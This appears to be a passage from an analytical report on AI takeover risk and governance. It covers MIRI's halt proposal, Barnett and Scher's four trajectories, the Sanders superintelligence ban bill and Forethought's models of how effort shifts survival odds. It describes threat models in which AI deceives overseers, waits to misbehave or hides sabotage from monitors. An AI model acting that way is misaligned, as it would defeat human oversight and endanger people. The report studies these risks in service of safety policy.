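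Cotra assumed racing and weak precautions for the sake of argument, and said she didn't necessarily believe those assumptions. She wanted to know what would happen without special preventive measures, so her "default" leaves out precautions that companies and governments will take anyway. If her three assumptions have a 40% chance of all being true, her argument implies a takeover risk of at least 20% from that scenario, plus whatever risk there is if any of them is false.

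By late 2026 the assumption of weak precautions was partly false, because OpenAI was monitoring its training runs for misalignment. The assumption about racing has been more accurate. Cotra was less hopeful than many safety researchers that companies would pause when AI was close to becoming dangerous. She expected somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to continue, and everyone else to feel pressure to keep up. Barnett and Scher also expect racing to continue unless governments stop it.

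Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and president, state the conclusion without Cotra's conditions in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents loss of control of superhuman AI as the one easy prediction in a field where most are hard. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book's policy conclusion needs two more claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must agree to one now, and that the book argues for these much less fully. Barnett and Scher give more support for the first claim by comparing a halt with the alternatives.

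### Four trajectories

The *light-touch* trajectory is closest to the world of 2025, when Barnett and Scher were writing. Governments leave AI to private companies, perhaps requiring better security. The companies race, foreign states steal their models, and openly released models help terrorists make biological weapons. Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive technology will keep pace, because they think some weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. They also doubt the arrangement can last, because governments won't leave such an important military technology alone. The US government's decision in 2026 to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models fits that prediction.

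In a *US national project*, the government takes over or combines the leading American efforts, keeps the technology from its rivals, and races to superintelligence so that it can control AI development everywhere. Fewer people could misuse the technology, but China might threaten war rather than accept permanent American dominance, and whoever ran the project could seize power at home. Barnett and Scher list seven kinds of failure, including losing the lead, misaligned AI and a power grab, any one of which would stop the project from achieving its aims. If the project had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all seven would be only 21%. Some failures would not be disasters, because if the project ran out of computing power, for instance, superintelligence might not be built.

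Under *threats of sabotage*, the United States and China each threaten to wreck the other's AI projects, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by destroying data centres, if those projects go too far. This could slow AI down without an agreement, but only if each country can see what its rival is doing and act before the rival gains a decisive advantage. Security would have to keep out terrorists but not enemy governments. Even if the two countries stopped fearing each other, they might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons.

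Barnett and Scher favour a trajectory in which governments first build an *off switch*, meaning the monitoring, legal powers and institutions needed to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Computer chips are the obvious thing to monitor, because advanced training needs many of them and few companies make them. When governments judge it necessary, they use the off switch to impose a *halt*, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. The halt might last for decades, until researchers have good reason to believe that progress can resume safely. Safe, narrow uses of AI in biology and medicine could continue.

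Barnett and Scher rate the risks on each trajectory as follows. "Lock-in" means the world gets permanently stuck with bad values or a bad regime.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

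The paper finds only the halt acceptable. Each of the other options has at least one high risk rating, and none reliably gives researchers enough time to solve alignment. A national project or a light-touch approach works only if alignment is easy enough to solve during a race.

These ratings describe each trajectory once the world is on it. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt, but the difficulty doesn't affect its risk ratings. A halt could therefore be the safest trajectory and still be a poor thing to work on, if no one can make it more likely.

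### A gain that comes in one large step

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 90% without a halt and 20% with one, and let *h* be the chance of a halt. The chance of survival is then

$$S = 0.8\,h + 0.1\,(1-h) = 0.1 + 0.7\,h$$

If a halt were certain, the chance of survival would rise from 10% to 80%. An effort that raises the chance of a halt by 0.1 percentage points would therefore raise the chance of survival by 0.07 points, which is 5.6 million lives in expectation with eight billion people alive. In the illustration based on Christiano's estimates, 10,000 person-years of work reduced the risk by five points, so a 0.07-point reduction would take 140 person-years. In this comparison, working for a halt is the better use of time if 140 person-years would raise the chance of a halt by more than 0.1 points.

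On MIRI's premises, measures that fall short of a halt gain very little. An extra safety test might catch one deceptive model, but it wouldn't show anyone how to build an honest one. If the United States stops and China doesn't, superintelligence arrives later but still arrives. So the value of governance is shaped like a step. It stays near the bottom as rules get stricter, and then jumps when the rules are strict enough, and apply widely enough, to stop superintelligence. (*AI 2040*, a plan for a ten-year slowdown by treaty, is a test of whether something less than an indefinite halt can capture much of the gain.)

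Although the outcome changes in a jump, the expected gain from effort can still rise smoothly. Most campaigns for a halt will change nothing, much as most votes don't decide an election, but each can slightly raise the chance of the jump.

The argument also requires "very little" to mean a very small amount. If a halt is unlikely, a safety measure that lowers the risk from 90% to 89.9% gains almost 0.1 percentage points, which is more than the 0.07 points from the campaign in the example. The campaign is the better choice only if the same resources, spent on smaller measures, would remove less than roughly one part in 1,300 of the risk. Someone could be as pessimistic as MIRI about the default course and still doubt that smaller measures would achieve so little. Yudkowsky himself has proposed measuring progress by the log-odds of survival, which gives small improvements much more credit when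 survival is unlikely.

In the comments on *The problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one person thought that AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level AI before it became superintelligent. If so, a 90% chance of takeover would fall to 30%, and measures that make good use of those years could be worth nearly as much as a halt. Another commenter replied that the main question was whether it is more valuable to improve the odds within that period or to steer towards a pause, and that nobody can model the period with much confidence.

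Smaller measures can also matter by raising *h*. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will one day want a halt. If they are unprepared and an attempt has a 50% chance of success, *h* is 10% and the chance of survival is 17%. If they have already built an off switch and an attempt has an 80% chance of success, *h* is 16% and the chance of survival is about 21%. This is why Barnett and Scher can recommend export controls and transparency rules even though these would not save anyone by themselves.

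The effect can also be negative. Barnett and Scher worry that governments will respond to an AI emergency with shallow patches. Suppose a patch reduces the risk of extinction if there is no halt from 90% to 89%, but reassures people enough to reduce the chance of a halt from 10% to 8%. The overall chance of survival then falls from 17% to 16.5%.

### Objections to the premises

The most direct objection is that the predicted catastrophe can't be tested in advance. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer, so they respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to one. Testing is also hard in Cotra's story about a model called Alex. Bad behaviour would appear to confirm the story, but good behaviour does little to refute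 it, because a model that behaves well may be trustworthy or may be waiting for a chance to misbehave.

The steps leading up to the catastrophe are easier to test. Researchers can check whether they can read a model's motives or make it follow a rule. Barnett and Scher suggest studying easier versions of the problem. If developers can't stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules, they will probably struggle to instil more complex kinds of safety, but steady success on such problems should lower MIRI's estimate.

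Shah's more specific objection is that training on short tasks will probably produce only short-term aims. Cotra's story depends on Alex planning further ahead, and she assumed that developers would deliberately train it to pursue long-term goals because that would make it more useful. Which of them is right depends partly on what companies choose to train, and rules could affect that. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the premises as open, which seems fair. A figure like 90% is justified only if the remaining doubts resolve mostly in one direction.

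MIRI replies to doubters that an off switch is worth having anyway, because building one doesn't commit anybody to using it and it would also help against terrorists and stolen models. Barnett and Scher add that even if alignment is easy, rushed developers could fail at it. The arithmetic partly supports this reply. Someone who sees only a one-in-five chance that the 90% and 20% figures are right, and thinks a halt would otherwise gain nothing, should still expect the effort in the example to gain 0.014 points. But this calculation leaves out the harm a halt would do if the danger were not real. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would delay AI's benefits and that an authoritarian government could abuse it.

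### Could a halt happen?

Barnett and Scher say that a halt lacks political support, so they mainly ask governments to preserve the option of halting later. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can give up a dangerous technology together. They admit that these precedents are weak, because AI will be extremely useful, economically and militarily, until the point where its development has to stop.

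In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the kind of agreement MIRI has in mind. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. Since the two countries don't trust each other, much of the proposal concerns verification. Chips are relatively easy to count, but better algorithms keep reducing the number a dangerous system needs. The agreement therefore has to restrict research as well, which is harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

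People who share MIRI's fears disagree about how to create it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book review*, incrementalists think a moderate message keeps them on good terms with academics, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful wording and might turn against AI if someone stated the danger bluntly. Each side believes its message is both true and more persuasive. In the example's terms, they disagree about what raises *h*.

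The best evidence on this argument in late 2026 is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

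Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. The bill has not become law. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a software engineer at Google DeepMind who, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

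The bill is stricter than MIRI's proposal in its definition of superintelligence, which covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "superintelligence" ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. That gives everyone who relies on current AI a reason to oppose the bill, a problem the MIRI draft tries to avoid. The bill has also lost some natural allies. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants a federal AI agency and is open to a pause lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

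Marcus's point about acting alone matters for whether the bill would lead to a worldwide halt. Barnett and Scher think an American halt could buy time for negotiations if the United States had a large lead, but that otherwise China would have to stop at the same time. If the bill had a 5% chance of passing and then a one-in-five chance of leading to a worldwide halt, it would add one percentage point to *h*, and so 0.7 percentage points to the probability of survival.

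The public is more favourable to a halt than Congress is. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the November elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, but this is weak evidence of support for a halt because people can oppose a data centre for its noise or electricity use.

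Sanders plans to try again in January, when, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, he will have a Senate majority behind him. Some of that majority may not support the bill, and President Trump could veto it. A halt is therefore still unlikely in the near term, though more likely than when Barnett and Scher wrote in May 2025. A narrower ban could require people to give up much less. Barnett and Scher describe AI that automates AI research as one possible route to superintelligence, so an enforceable ban on such AI might bring some of the benefit of a halt if other countries joined.

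## Why effort counts most when the outcome is in doubt

Suppose a campaigner wants a city council to pass a bill and thinks the chances are even. In one case, the council members are undecided and will listen to their constituents. In another, the mayor has already taken a firm position that most members will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know which side the mayor is on. Although the odds are even in both cases, lobbying the members looks more promising in the first. In the second, the result is nearly settled, and a few conversations with them probably won't change it.

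The example opens Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which Fin Moorhouse wrote from an original idea by Owen Cotton-Barratt. Carlo Leonardo Attubato suggested the formal model, which they call the *hidden-difficulty model*. It casts doubt on the inference that governance can gain a lot if catastrophe is likely, because a nearly certain catastrophe may be as hard to change as a vote the mayor controls.

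### A fixed push on the odds

The odds of an outcome are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance means odds of 1, a 90% chance means odds of 9, and a 10% chance means odds of one ninth. The model assumes that one unit of effort adds a fixed amount, α, to the logarithm of the odds, whatever the odds were to begin with. That is the same as multiplying the odds by a fixed factor. If *B* is the log-odds without the extra effort and *E* is the amount of extra effort, the chance of success is

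$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(B+\alpha E)}}$$

The gain from a little more effort is the slope of this curve:

$$\frac{dp}{dE} = \alpha\,p\,(1-p)$$

Forethought calls this gain *movability*. It is largest when the chance of success, *p*, is 50%, and it shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. For example, doubling the odds raises a 1% chance of success to about 2%, a 50% chance to 67%, and a 99% chance to about 99.5%.

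The table applies the formula to survival. In the third column, α is 0.01, so a unit of effort raises the odds of survival by about 1%. The last column instead assumes that a unit of effort removes 0.5% of the risk, however large the risk is. With a cut of that size, both assumptions give the same result when the chance of survival is 50%.

| Default chance of survival | Movability | Gain if α = 0.01 | Gain from removing 0.5% of the risk |
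|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0099α | 0.0099 points | 0.005 points |
| 95% | 0.0475α | 0.0475 points | 0.025 points |
| 90% | 0.09α | 0.09 points | 0.05 points |
| 50% | 0.25α | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| 10% | 0.09α | 0.09 points | 0.45 points |
| 1% | 0.0099α | 0.0099 points | 0.495 points |

### Where pessimism stops implying larger gains

As the default chance of survival falls from 99% to 50%, the gain from a unit of effort rises about 25-fold, so greater pessimism implies larger gains over that range. Below 50%, the gain shrinks as the chance falls, and at 1% it is no larger than it was at 99%.

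The marginal gain from effort is the same at a 90% chance of a good outcome as at a 10% chance. Shah's 2019 estimate was a 90% chance of safety, and a 10% chance of survival is a reasonable illustration of MIRI's view if there is no halt. If Shah and MIRI agreed on α, they would agree about what one more unit of effort achieves, even though they disagree about almost everything else.

If an effort shifts the log-odds of a bad outcome by a fixed amount, it gains about five times as much when the default risk is 60% as when it is 5%. If it instead cut the risk by a fixed proportion, it would gain twelve times as much. With the fixed log-odds shift, the effort gains the same at a 95% risk as at 5%, and about a fifth of that at 99%.

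The two assumptions are similar when survival is likely, because the share of the risk that a fixed push removes, αp, falls only by half as *p* goes from nearly 100% to 50%. In an example from the paper's appendix, raising a chance from 98% to 99% and raising it from 80% to 90% both close half of the remaining gap. Under a framework like 80,000 Hours', they are therefore equally tractable, although the second raises the chance by ten times as much. Their effects on the odds are also similar, since the first multiplies the odds by about 2 and the second by 2.25. But halving a 99% risk means raising the chance of survival from 1% to 50.5%, which multiplies the odds by 101. Anyone who expects the same effort to halve a 2% risk and a 99% risk is assuming that it has a far larger effect on the odds in the second case.

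Which assumption fits AI depends partly on how the routes to success and failure combine. Suppose survival needs only one of several independent safeguards to work. A new safeguard with a 1-in-200 chance of working then removes 0.5% of the remaining risk, and this proportion is the same whether that risk is high or low. Christiano's reasons for optimism in 2019 had this form, since any one of them would have been enough.

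Now suppose there are several independent dangers, any one of which is fatal. Making one less likely multiplies the chance of survival by some factor, so it gains very little if survival was already unlikely. The seven ways Barnett and Scher expect a US national project to fail have this structure. A fixed increase in the log-odds of survival falls between the two structures, because its gain is proportional to the chance of survival multiplied by the risk.

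Researchers could also compare how the same measure performs in easier and harder conditions. If a monitor catches the same share of sabotage attempts whether an AI system makes them often or rarely, that favours the equal cut. If the systems that attempt more sabotage are also better at hiding it, the share falls as the danger grows, as in the log-odds model. The evidence is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading models are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests a falling share, though it compared models of different ability, and a more able model isn't necessarily more inclined to sabotage. The forecasts about synthetic influenza suggest the opposite, because experts expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk even in the more dangerous scenario.

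### When nobody knows the true chance

So far *p* has been a known number. For the campaigner facing the obedient council, the true chance is near 0% or near 100%, and the campaigner puts it at even odds only because they don't know which.

To apply this idea to civilisation, Forethought imagines running many copies of the present world with tiny differences in their starting conditions. The share of copies that end well is the "objective" chance *p*. If α doesn't depend on *p*, expected movability is α times the average of p(1−p). That average equals the average of *p* minus the average of *p*². The average of *p*² is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

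$$\text{expected movability} = \alpha\left[\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p}) - \mathrm{Var}(p)\right]$$

where *p̄* is the mean. For a given mean, uncertainty about the true chance can therefore only reduce expected movability.

If the chance of survival is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, its mean is 50% and its variance is 0.45², or 0.2025. Expected movability is then 0.25α − 0.2025α = 0.0475α, less than a fifth of the 0.25α for a chance known to be 50%. This is because movability is 0.0475α at both 5% and 95%.

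Moorhouse's forum summary, *Is flourishing predetermined?*, describes two views that someone who puts the chance of a flourishing future at 10% might hold. They might think that the outcome depends on what people do. Or they might be about 90% sure that humanity is effectively doomed to miss it, and otherwise think it basically guaranteed. If the true chance is exactly 0% or exactly 100%, effort cannot change it.

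Less extreme uncertainty has a smaller effect. If every value of *p* between 0% and 100% is equally plausible, expected movability is a third lower than if *p* were known to be 50%. The Jeffreys prior, a standard way to represent ignorance about a probability, puts more weight near 0% and 100%, which halves expected movability. Someone even more uncertain might find odds of 10,000 to 1 against, even odds and 10,000 to 1 in favour about equally plausible. Spreading belief evenly over log-odds between those limits reduces expected movability by 78%.

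When experts disagree, averaging their forecasts before applying the formula can overstate the gain from effort. Someone who gives equal credence to a 90% and a 10% chance of survival has an average forecast of 50%, which gives a movability of 0.25α. But movability is 0.09α at both 90% and 10%, so its expected value is 0.09α, and averaging first overstates it almost threefold.

### A mistake about problems that need one big push

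Two years earlier, Moorhouse had warned about a related mistake under his forum name, finm. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) discusses problems that yield their value only when completely solved, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Completing 99 of the 100 steps is worth far less than completing all of them, and Fermat could not have known whether the proof needed six more months or three more centuries.

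If the effort needed to solve a problem could be ten times more or ten times less than people think, a focused push to solve it will probably turn out to be insufficient or unnecessary. People sometimes say that all the value of solving the problem is at stake, because the world isn't on track to solve it and a focused push would, but this assumes they know how much effort it needs. Moorhouse recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that one probably won't make the difference while recognising that a small chance of doing so can justify the work.

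In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that uncertainty can also raise the value of effort. If someone's best guess is that a problem will go unsolved even with their help, the outlook is less bleak once they consider that it might be easier than they think. This is consistent with the formula, because allowing for easier worlds also changes the mean. Suppose a pessimist is certain that the chance of survival is 1%, so movability is 0.0099α. If they come to think that 1% and 50% are equally likely to be the true chance, expected movability rises to about 0.13α, about thirteen times as much. About 96% of that comes from the 50% case.

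A pessimist should choose efforts that would work if the chance of a good outcome were 50%, even while thinking the true chance may well be 1%. The advice is different if effort cuts the risk by the same proportion in every world, because the more dangerous world then always accounts for more of the gain.

### A 60% reduction for flourishing

Forethought applies the model mainly to flourishing, the chance of a mostly great future given survival. As a best guess, Moorhouse gives most of his credence to a true chance very close to zero, about 10% to one between 10% and 95%, and a little to one near 100%. This uncertainty reduces expected movability by about 60% compared with treating the distribution's average as certain.

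Two considerations pulled his distribution in different directions. If the fate of each civilisation is mostly fixed by the time it reaches our level of technology, learning more about ours should push the estimate towards 0% or 100%. But ours looks undecided. It is not obviously heading for a rigid world government or a collapse of good will, but it isn't conspicuously cautious or cooperative either. He gave the second somewhat more weight.

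He expects uncertainty to reduce the movability of survival less than that of flourishing, because people know more about survival. Humanity has come close to nuclear war, which is strong evidence that survival isn't guaranteed. People can also easily describe a way to survive, since they have managed with present technology and could in principle advance only cautiously from here. He still takes seriously the possibility that AI takeover is very easy to avert, and the possibility that building superintelligence dooms everyone. On his numbers, survival looks about twice as promising relative to flourishing as it did before, which implies that uncertainty reduces its movability by only about a fifth.

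These figures are one person's guesses about quantities nobody can observe, and Moorhouse is cautious about them. He is also struck by how small the reductions are, even for distributions in which the outcome seems almost predetermined. A factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in everything else. For someone choosing between governance projects, a rough estimate of α for each project is probably more useful than a careful estimate of the variance.

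### Yudkowsky's unit of progress

Yudkowsky proposed in 2022 that people measure their efforts by how much they raise the log-odds of humanity's survival. He called this measure "dignity". One bit of dignity is a doubling of the odds, so a project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit. He published the proposal on April Fool's Day but meant most of it seriously.

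Yudkowsky's reason was largely psychological. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to his proposal, quotes his remark that the world's prospects are "in the basement of the logistic success curve", where doubling the chance of survival takes it "from 0% to 0%". The logistic success curve is the S-shaped curve used in the hidden-difficulty model, and the phrase goes back at least to MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue Yudkowsky published in 2017. People whose chances are that low may lose motivation if they look only at the probability, but they can see their progress in log-odds, because the curve is a straight line on that scale.

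Christiano disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's post but liked the unit, because it helps people with different estimates of the risk talk to each other. In his example, a great success in alignment research might lower his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The risk falls by half in Christiano's estimate and by about 1% in Yudkowsky's, but the odds of survival roughly double in both. So they agree about how much the research helped, even though they disagree about how much difficulty remains.

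Another commenter on the post gave a reason why α might be constant. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research passes some threshold, and that quality depends partly on luck. Suppose also that this luck follows a logistic distribution, which is similar to a bell curve but has slightly fatter tails. Then equal improvements in average quality raise the log-odds of success by equal amounts, wherever the threshold is. The argument depends on the shape of the distribution, which nobody knows.

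But the unit measures progress on the problem, not the value of that progress. In Christiano's example, the chance of survival rises by ten points on his estimate and by one point on Yudkowsky's. Treating all bits as equally valuable would also lead to bad choices between gambles. Suppose one policy guarantees a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is a coin flip between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. The coin flip is better because it gives a 0.55% chance of survival on average. But its average log-odds are the same as those of a 0.32% chance, so someone maximising average log-odds would choose the first policy.

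Measuring contributions by how much they multiply the odds makes more sense when there will be many of them. Suppose the chance of survival is 1% and five projects each double the odds, raising the chance to about 24%. The first project to finish appears to add only one percentage point and the last more than ten, but without any one of them the final chance would be about 14%. Each project is therefore worth about ten points, given the other four. A contribution's value depends on the chance of survival once everyone else's expected effort is included, so a pessimist who ignores that effort will undervalue the contribution.

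*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the aim of maximising log-odds but recommends a different attitude, taken from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly should work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as though one of them is coming, rather than try to lose by less. For a pessimist, this is similar to choosing efforts that will help if the chance of survival turns out to be nearer 50%.

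Commenters on the essay saw a danger in this, because a card player can list the outs but nobody knows all the ways AI development might go well. People who believe they have found the only way to win may take drastic action that ruins better chances they hadn't noticed. As one commenter observed, a plan that does huge damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem.

### Karnofsky's zone where things could go many ways

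Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, thinks humanity's chances are not so low that extra effort would barely improve them. In 2023 he argued that AI risk could go many different ways, that extra effort is most valuable when the outcome is this uncertain, and that every improvement helps. He put the chance of avoiding AI takeover above 10% even if the community working on it hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries.

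Someone who thinks failure is almost certain tends to look for a plan that could change everything, and to see little point in anything else. Karnofsky prefers to talk about a playbook, a set of measures that each help a little if they partly succeed and a lot if they fully succeed. His list included alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security. He thought even loose standards that companies can evade might make them somewhat more careful and give governments something to copy when they decide to regulate.

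By July 2025 he was putting the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity stays reckless, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10. His hope was that AI systems of roughly human level would be safe enough to do useful work under fairly simple precautions. A few months of their work could amount to millions of person-years of research on alignment and related problems before superintelligence arrives. He also said that he saw no way to reach an actually low level of risk without government policy. (Karnofsky's wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company.)

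In the model, effort changes the odds most when the chance of success is 50%, but only if the outcome is still open, rather than already settled but unknown to us. Karnofsky's own account includes a good deal of this ignorance. He has written that aligning human-level AI might be trivially easy or fiendishly hard, that humanity could be doomed even if its efforts go as well as anyone could reasonably expect, and that it could be fine even if they go about as badly as possible. In either of those last two cases, effort would not change the outcome.

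Suppose the true chance of survival is equally likely to be 1%, 50% or 99%. The average is 50%, but expected movability is 0.09α, the same as for a known 90% or 10%, and 93% of it comes from the 50% case. Karnofsky could still be right that marginal effort is very valuable, since 0.09α is nine times the movability at a known 1%. But a 50% estimate alone doesn't show that AI risk is in the most movable zone. That would take evidence that decisions still to come, such as whether a company monitors a training run or a government requires an audit, often determine the outcome.

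### What a fixed push leaves out

Forethought acknowledges that α varies enormously between problems. A very unlikely outcome can be easier to influence than one with even odds if its α is large enough. Comparing a 10% with a 90% chance of survival therefore doesn't show which actions are best. A government official who can order a company to stop training a model has a much larger α than someone who writes to a newspaper about it.

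A more serious problem is that α may depend on *p*. In that case the two are not separable, and the formula with the variance no longer holds. The equal proportional cut is a special case of this, in which α is proportional to 1/*p*. A unit of effort would have to move the log-odds 50 times as far when the chance of survival is 1% as when it is 50%. That seems unlikely as a general rule, but it could be true of a particular measure, such as a new safeguard that works independently of everything else.

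Effort can also be least effective where the stakes are highest. finm illustrates this with a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin flip. One puzzle pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1% chance of being solvable in an hour. The other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. An hour's work on the box is worth less than $1, but multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of success (about one half) gives about $250. Multiplying the average size of AI risk by the average effectiveness of governance could overstate the value of governance in the same way, if governance works mainly in the worlds that were already fairly safe.

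*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that one problem can be a hundred times less tractable than another only if the second is unusually tractable, returns to effort are far from logarithmic, or the first has no feasible plan of attack. Strong pessimists about AI do claim that there is no feasible plan for aligning superintelligence soon. Few of them would say the same about governance, because governments know how to restrict chips and close laboratories, even if they are unwilling to.

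In a different model, effort does not count most at even odds. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, Global Priorities Project, 2014) assumes that a problem is solved once total effort reaches some unknown amount. If that amount is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude within some range, each doubling of total effort within that range adds the same chance of success. Suppose solving a problem takes between 1,000 and a million person-years. After 10,000 person-years, the chance of having solved it is one third, and another 10,000 would add ten percentage points. The next single person-year would add about a 1 in 69,000 chance.

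On this model, the gain from the next person-year depends on how much work people have already done and how wide the range is, but not on whether the chance of success so far is 10%, 50% or 90%, as long as total effort is still inside the range. How neglected a problem is therefore matters more than how pessimistic the forecasts are. If a frightening forecast leads ten times as many people to work on a problem, each further person adds about a tenth as much.

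For governance, the most important limit of the formula α·p(1−p) is that it gives the slope of a curve, so it is accurate only for small changes, and a treaty or a worldwide halt could make a large one. If such an effort multiplied the odds of survival by nine, a default chance of 90% would rise to 98.8%, a gain of about nine points, while a default chance of 10% would rise to 50%, a gain of 40 points. A small effort would gain the same amount in both cases, but this large one gains more than four times as much in the more dangerous case. Pessimists can therefore expect a great deal from governance as a whole and very little from one more safety test without contradicting themselves, which is roughly MIRI's position.

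A small effort can also make a large step more likely, and the model then applies to the chance of that step. Suppose, as in the example based on MIRI's view, that the chance of survival is 10% without a halt and 80% with one. If *h* is the chance of a halt, and a unit of campaigning shifts its log-odds by α, the campaign raises the chance of survival by 0.7α·h(1−h). This gain is largest when the halt is most in doubt, at *h* = 50%, whatever the chance of survival. The same effort could instead go to smaller safety measures that help only if there is no halt. If they shift the log-odds of survival without a halt by α, they raise the overall chance of survival by 0.09α·(1−h). The campaign is therefore the better choice if *h* is above about 13%, while at 5% the smaller measures gain more than twice as much. This threshold assumes the same α for both kinds of work. For a campaigner with unusual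 access to the people who would negotiate a halt, the campaign could be the better choice even if *h* is much lower.

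## What a reduction in risk is worth: a philosopher's and an economists' model

Movability measures how many percentage points an effort adds to the chance of survival, but not how much each point is worth. A point's value depends on how long civilisation lasts afterwards. Someone who thinks this century is very dangerous may have reason to expect later centuries to be dangerous too, in which case surviving this one is worth less.

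### Why more danger need not mean more to gain

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving two centuries is then (1−r)², the chance of surviving three is (1−r)³, and so on. Adding up the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

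$$V = v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + (1-r)^3 + \dots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Now suppose an effort removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f·r. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus v(1−r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

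$$f r \times \frac{v}{r} = f v$$

and the level of risk has dropped out. Halving a 20% risk gains ten percentage points of survival, and halving a 2% risk gains only one. But each point is worth a tenth as much in the more dangerous world, because the survivors soon face the same danger again. Both efforts are worth half a century. On these assumptions, removing a tenth of a 60% risk is worth no more than removing a tenth of a 5% risk, and the twelvefold advantage disappears.

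Under other assumptions about what an effort achieves, the effort is worth less when the risk is higher. If it removes one percentage point of risk whatever the starting level, it gains 0.5v when the risk is 2% but only 0.05v when the risk is 20%. If it adds a small fixed amount α to the log-odds of survival, it gains α(1−r)v, which also shrinks as the risk r rises.

Thorstad also considers cases where later centuries are worth more than the present one. If their value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 0.5v at a 20% risk and 5v at 2%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gains are 4.5v and 495v. Growth strengthens the case for reducing risk at both levels, but more so for optimists, because they think humanity is more likely to survive into the more valuable centuries.

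Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. A gain of f·v can be enormous and still fall well short of that. With eight billion people, a century contains 800 billion years of life, so halving this century's risk is worth 400 billion years of life, or 40 million for each person-year of work in the illustration based on Christiano's estimates. But removing a trillionth of the risk is worth less than one year of life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

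### If the danger passes

The risk drops out of the formula only if later centuries are as dangerous as this one. Many people who worry about present risk believe instead that humanity is in a *time of perils*, an idea often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

Suppose the risk is *r* this century and a much lower *s* in every century after it. Surviving this century is then worth v/s, so removing a fraction *f* of its risk gains

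$$f r \times \frac{v}{s} = \frac{f r v}{s}$$

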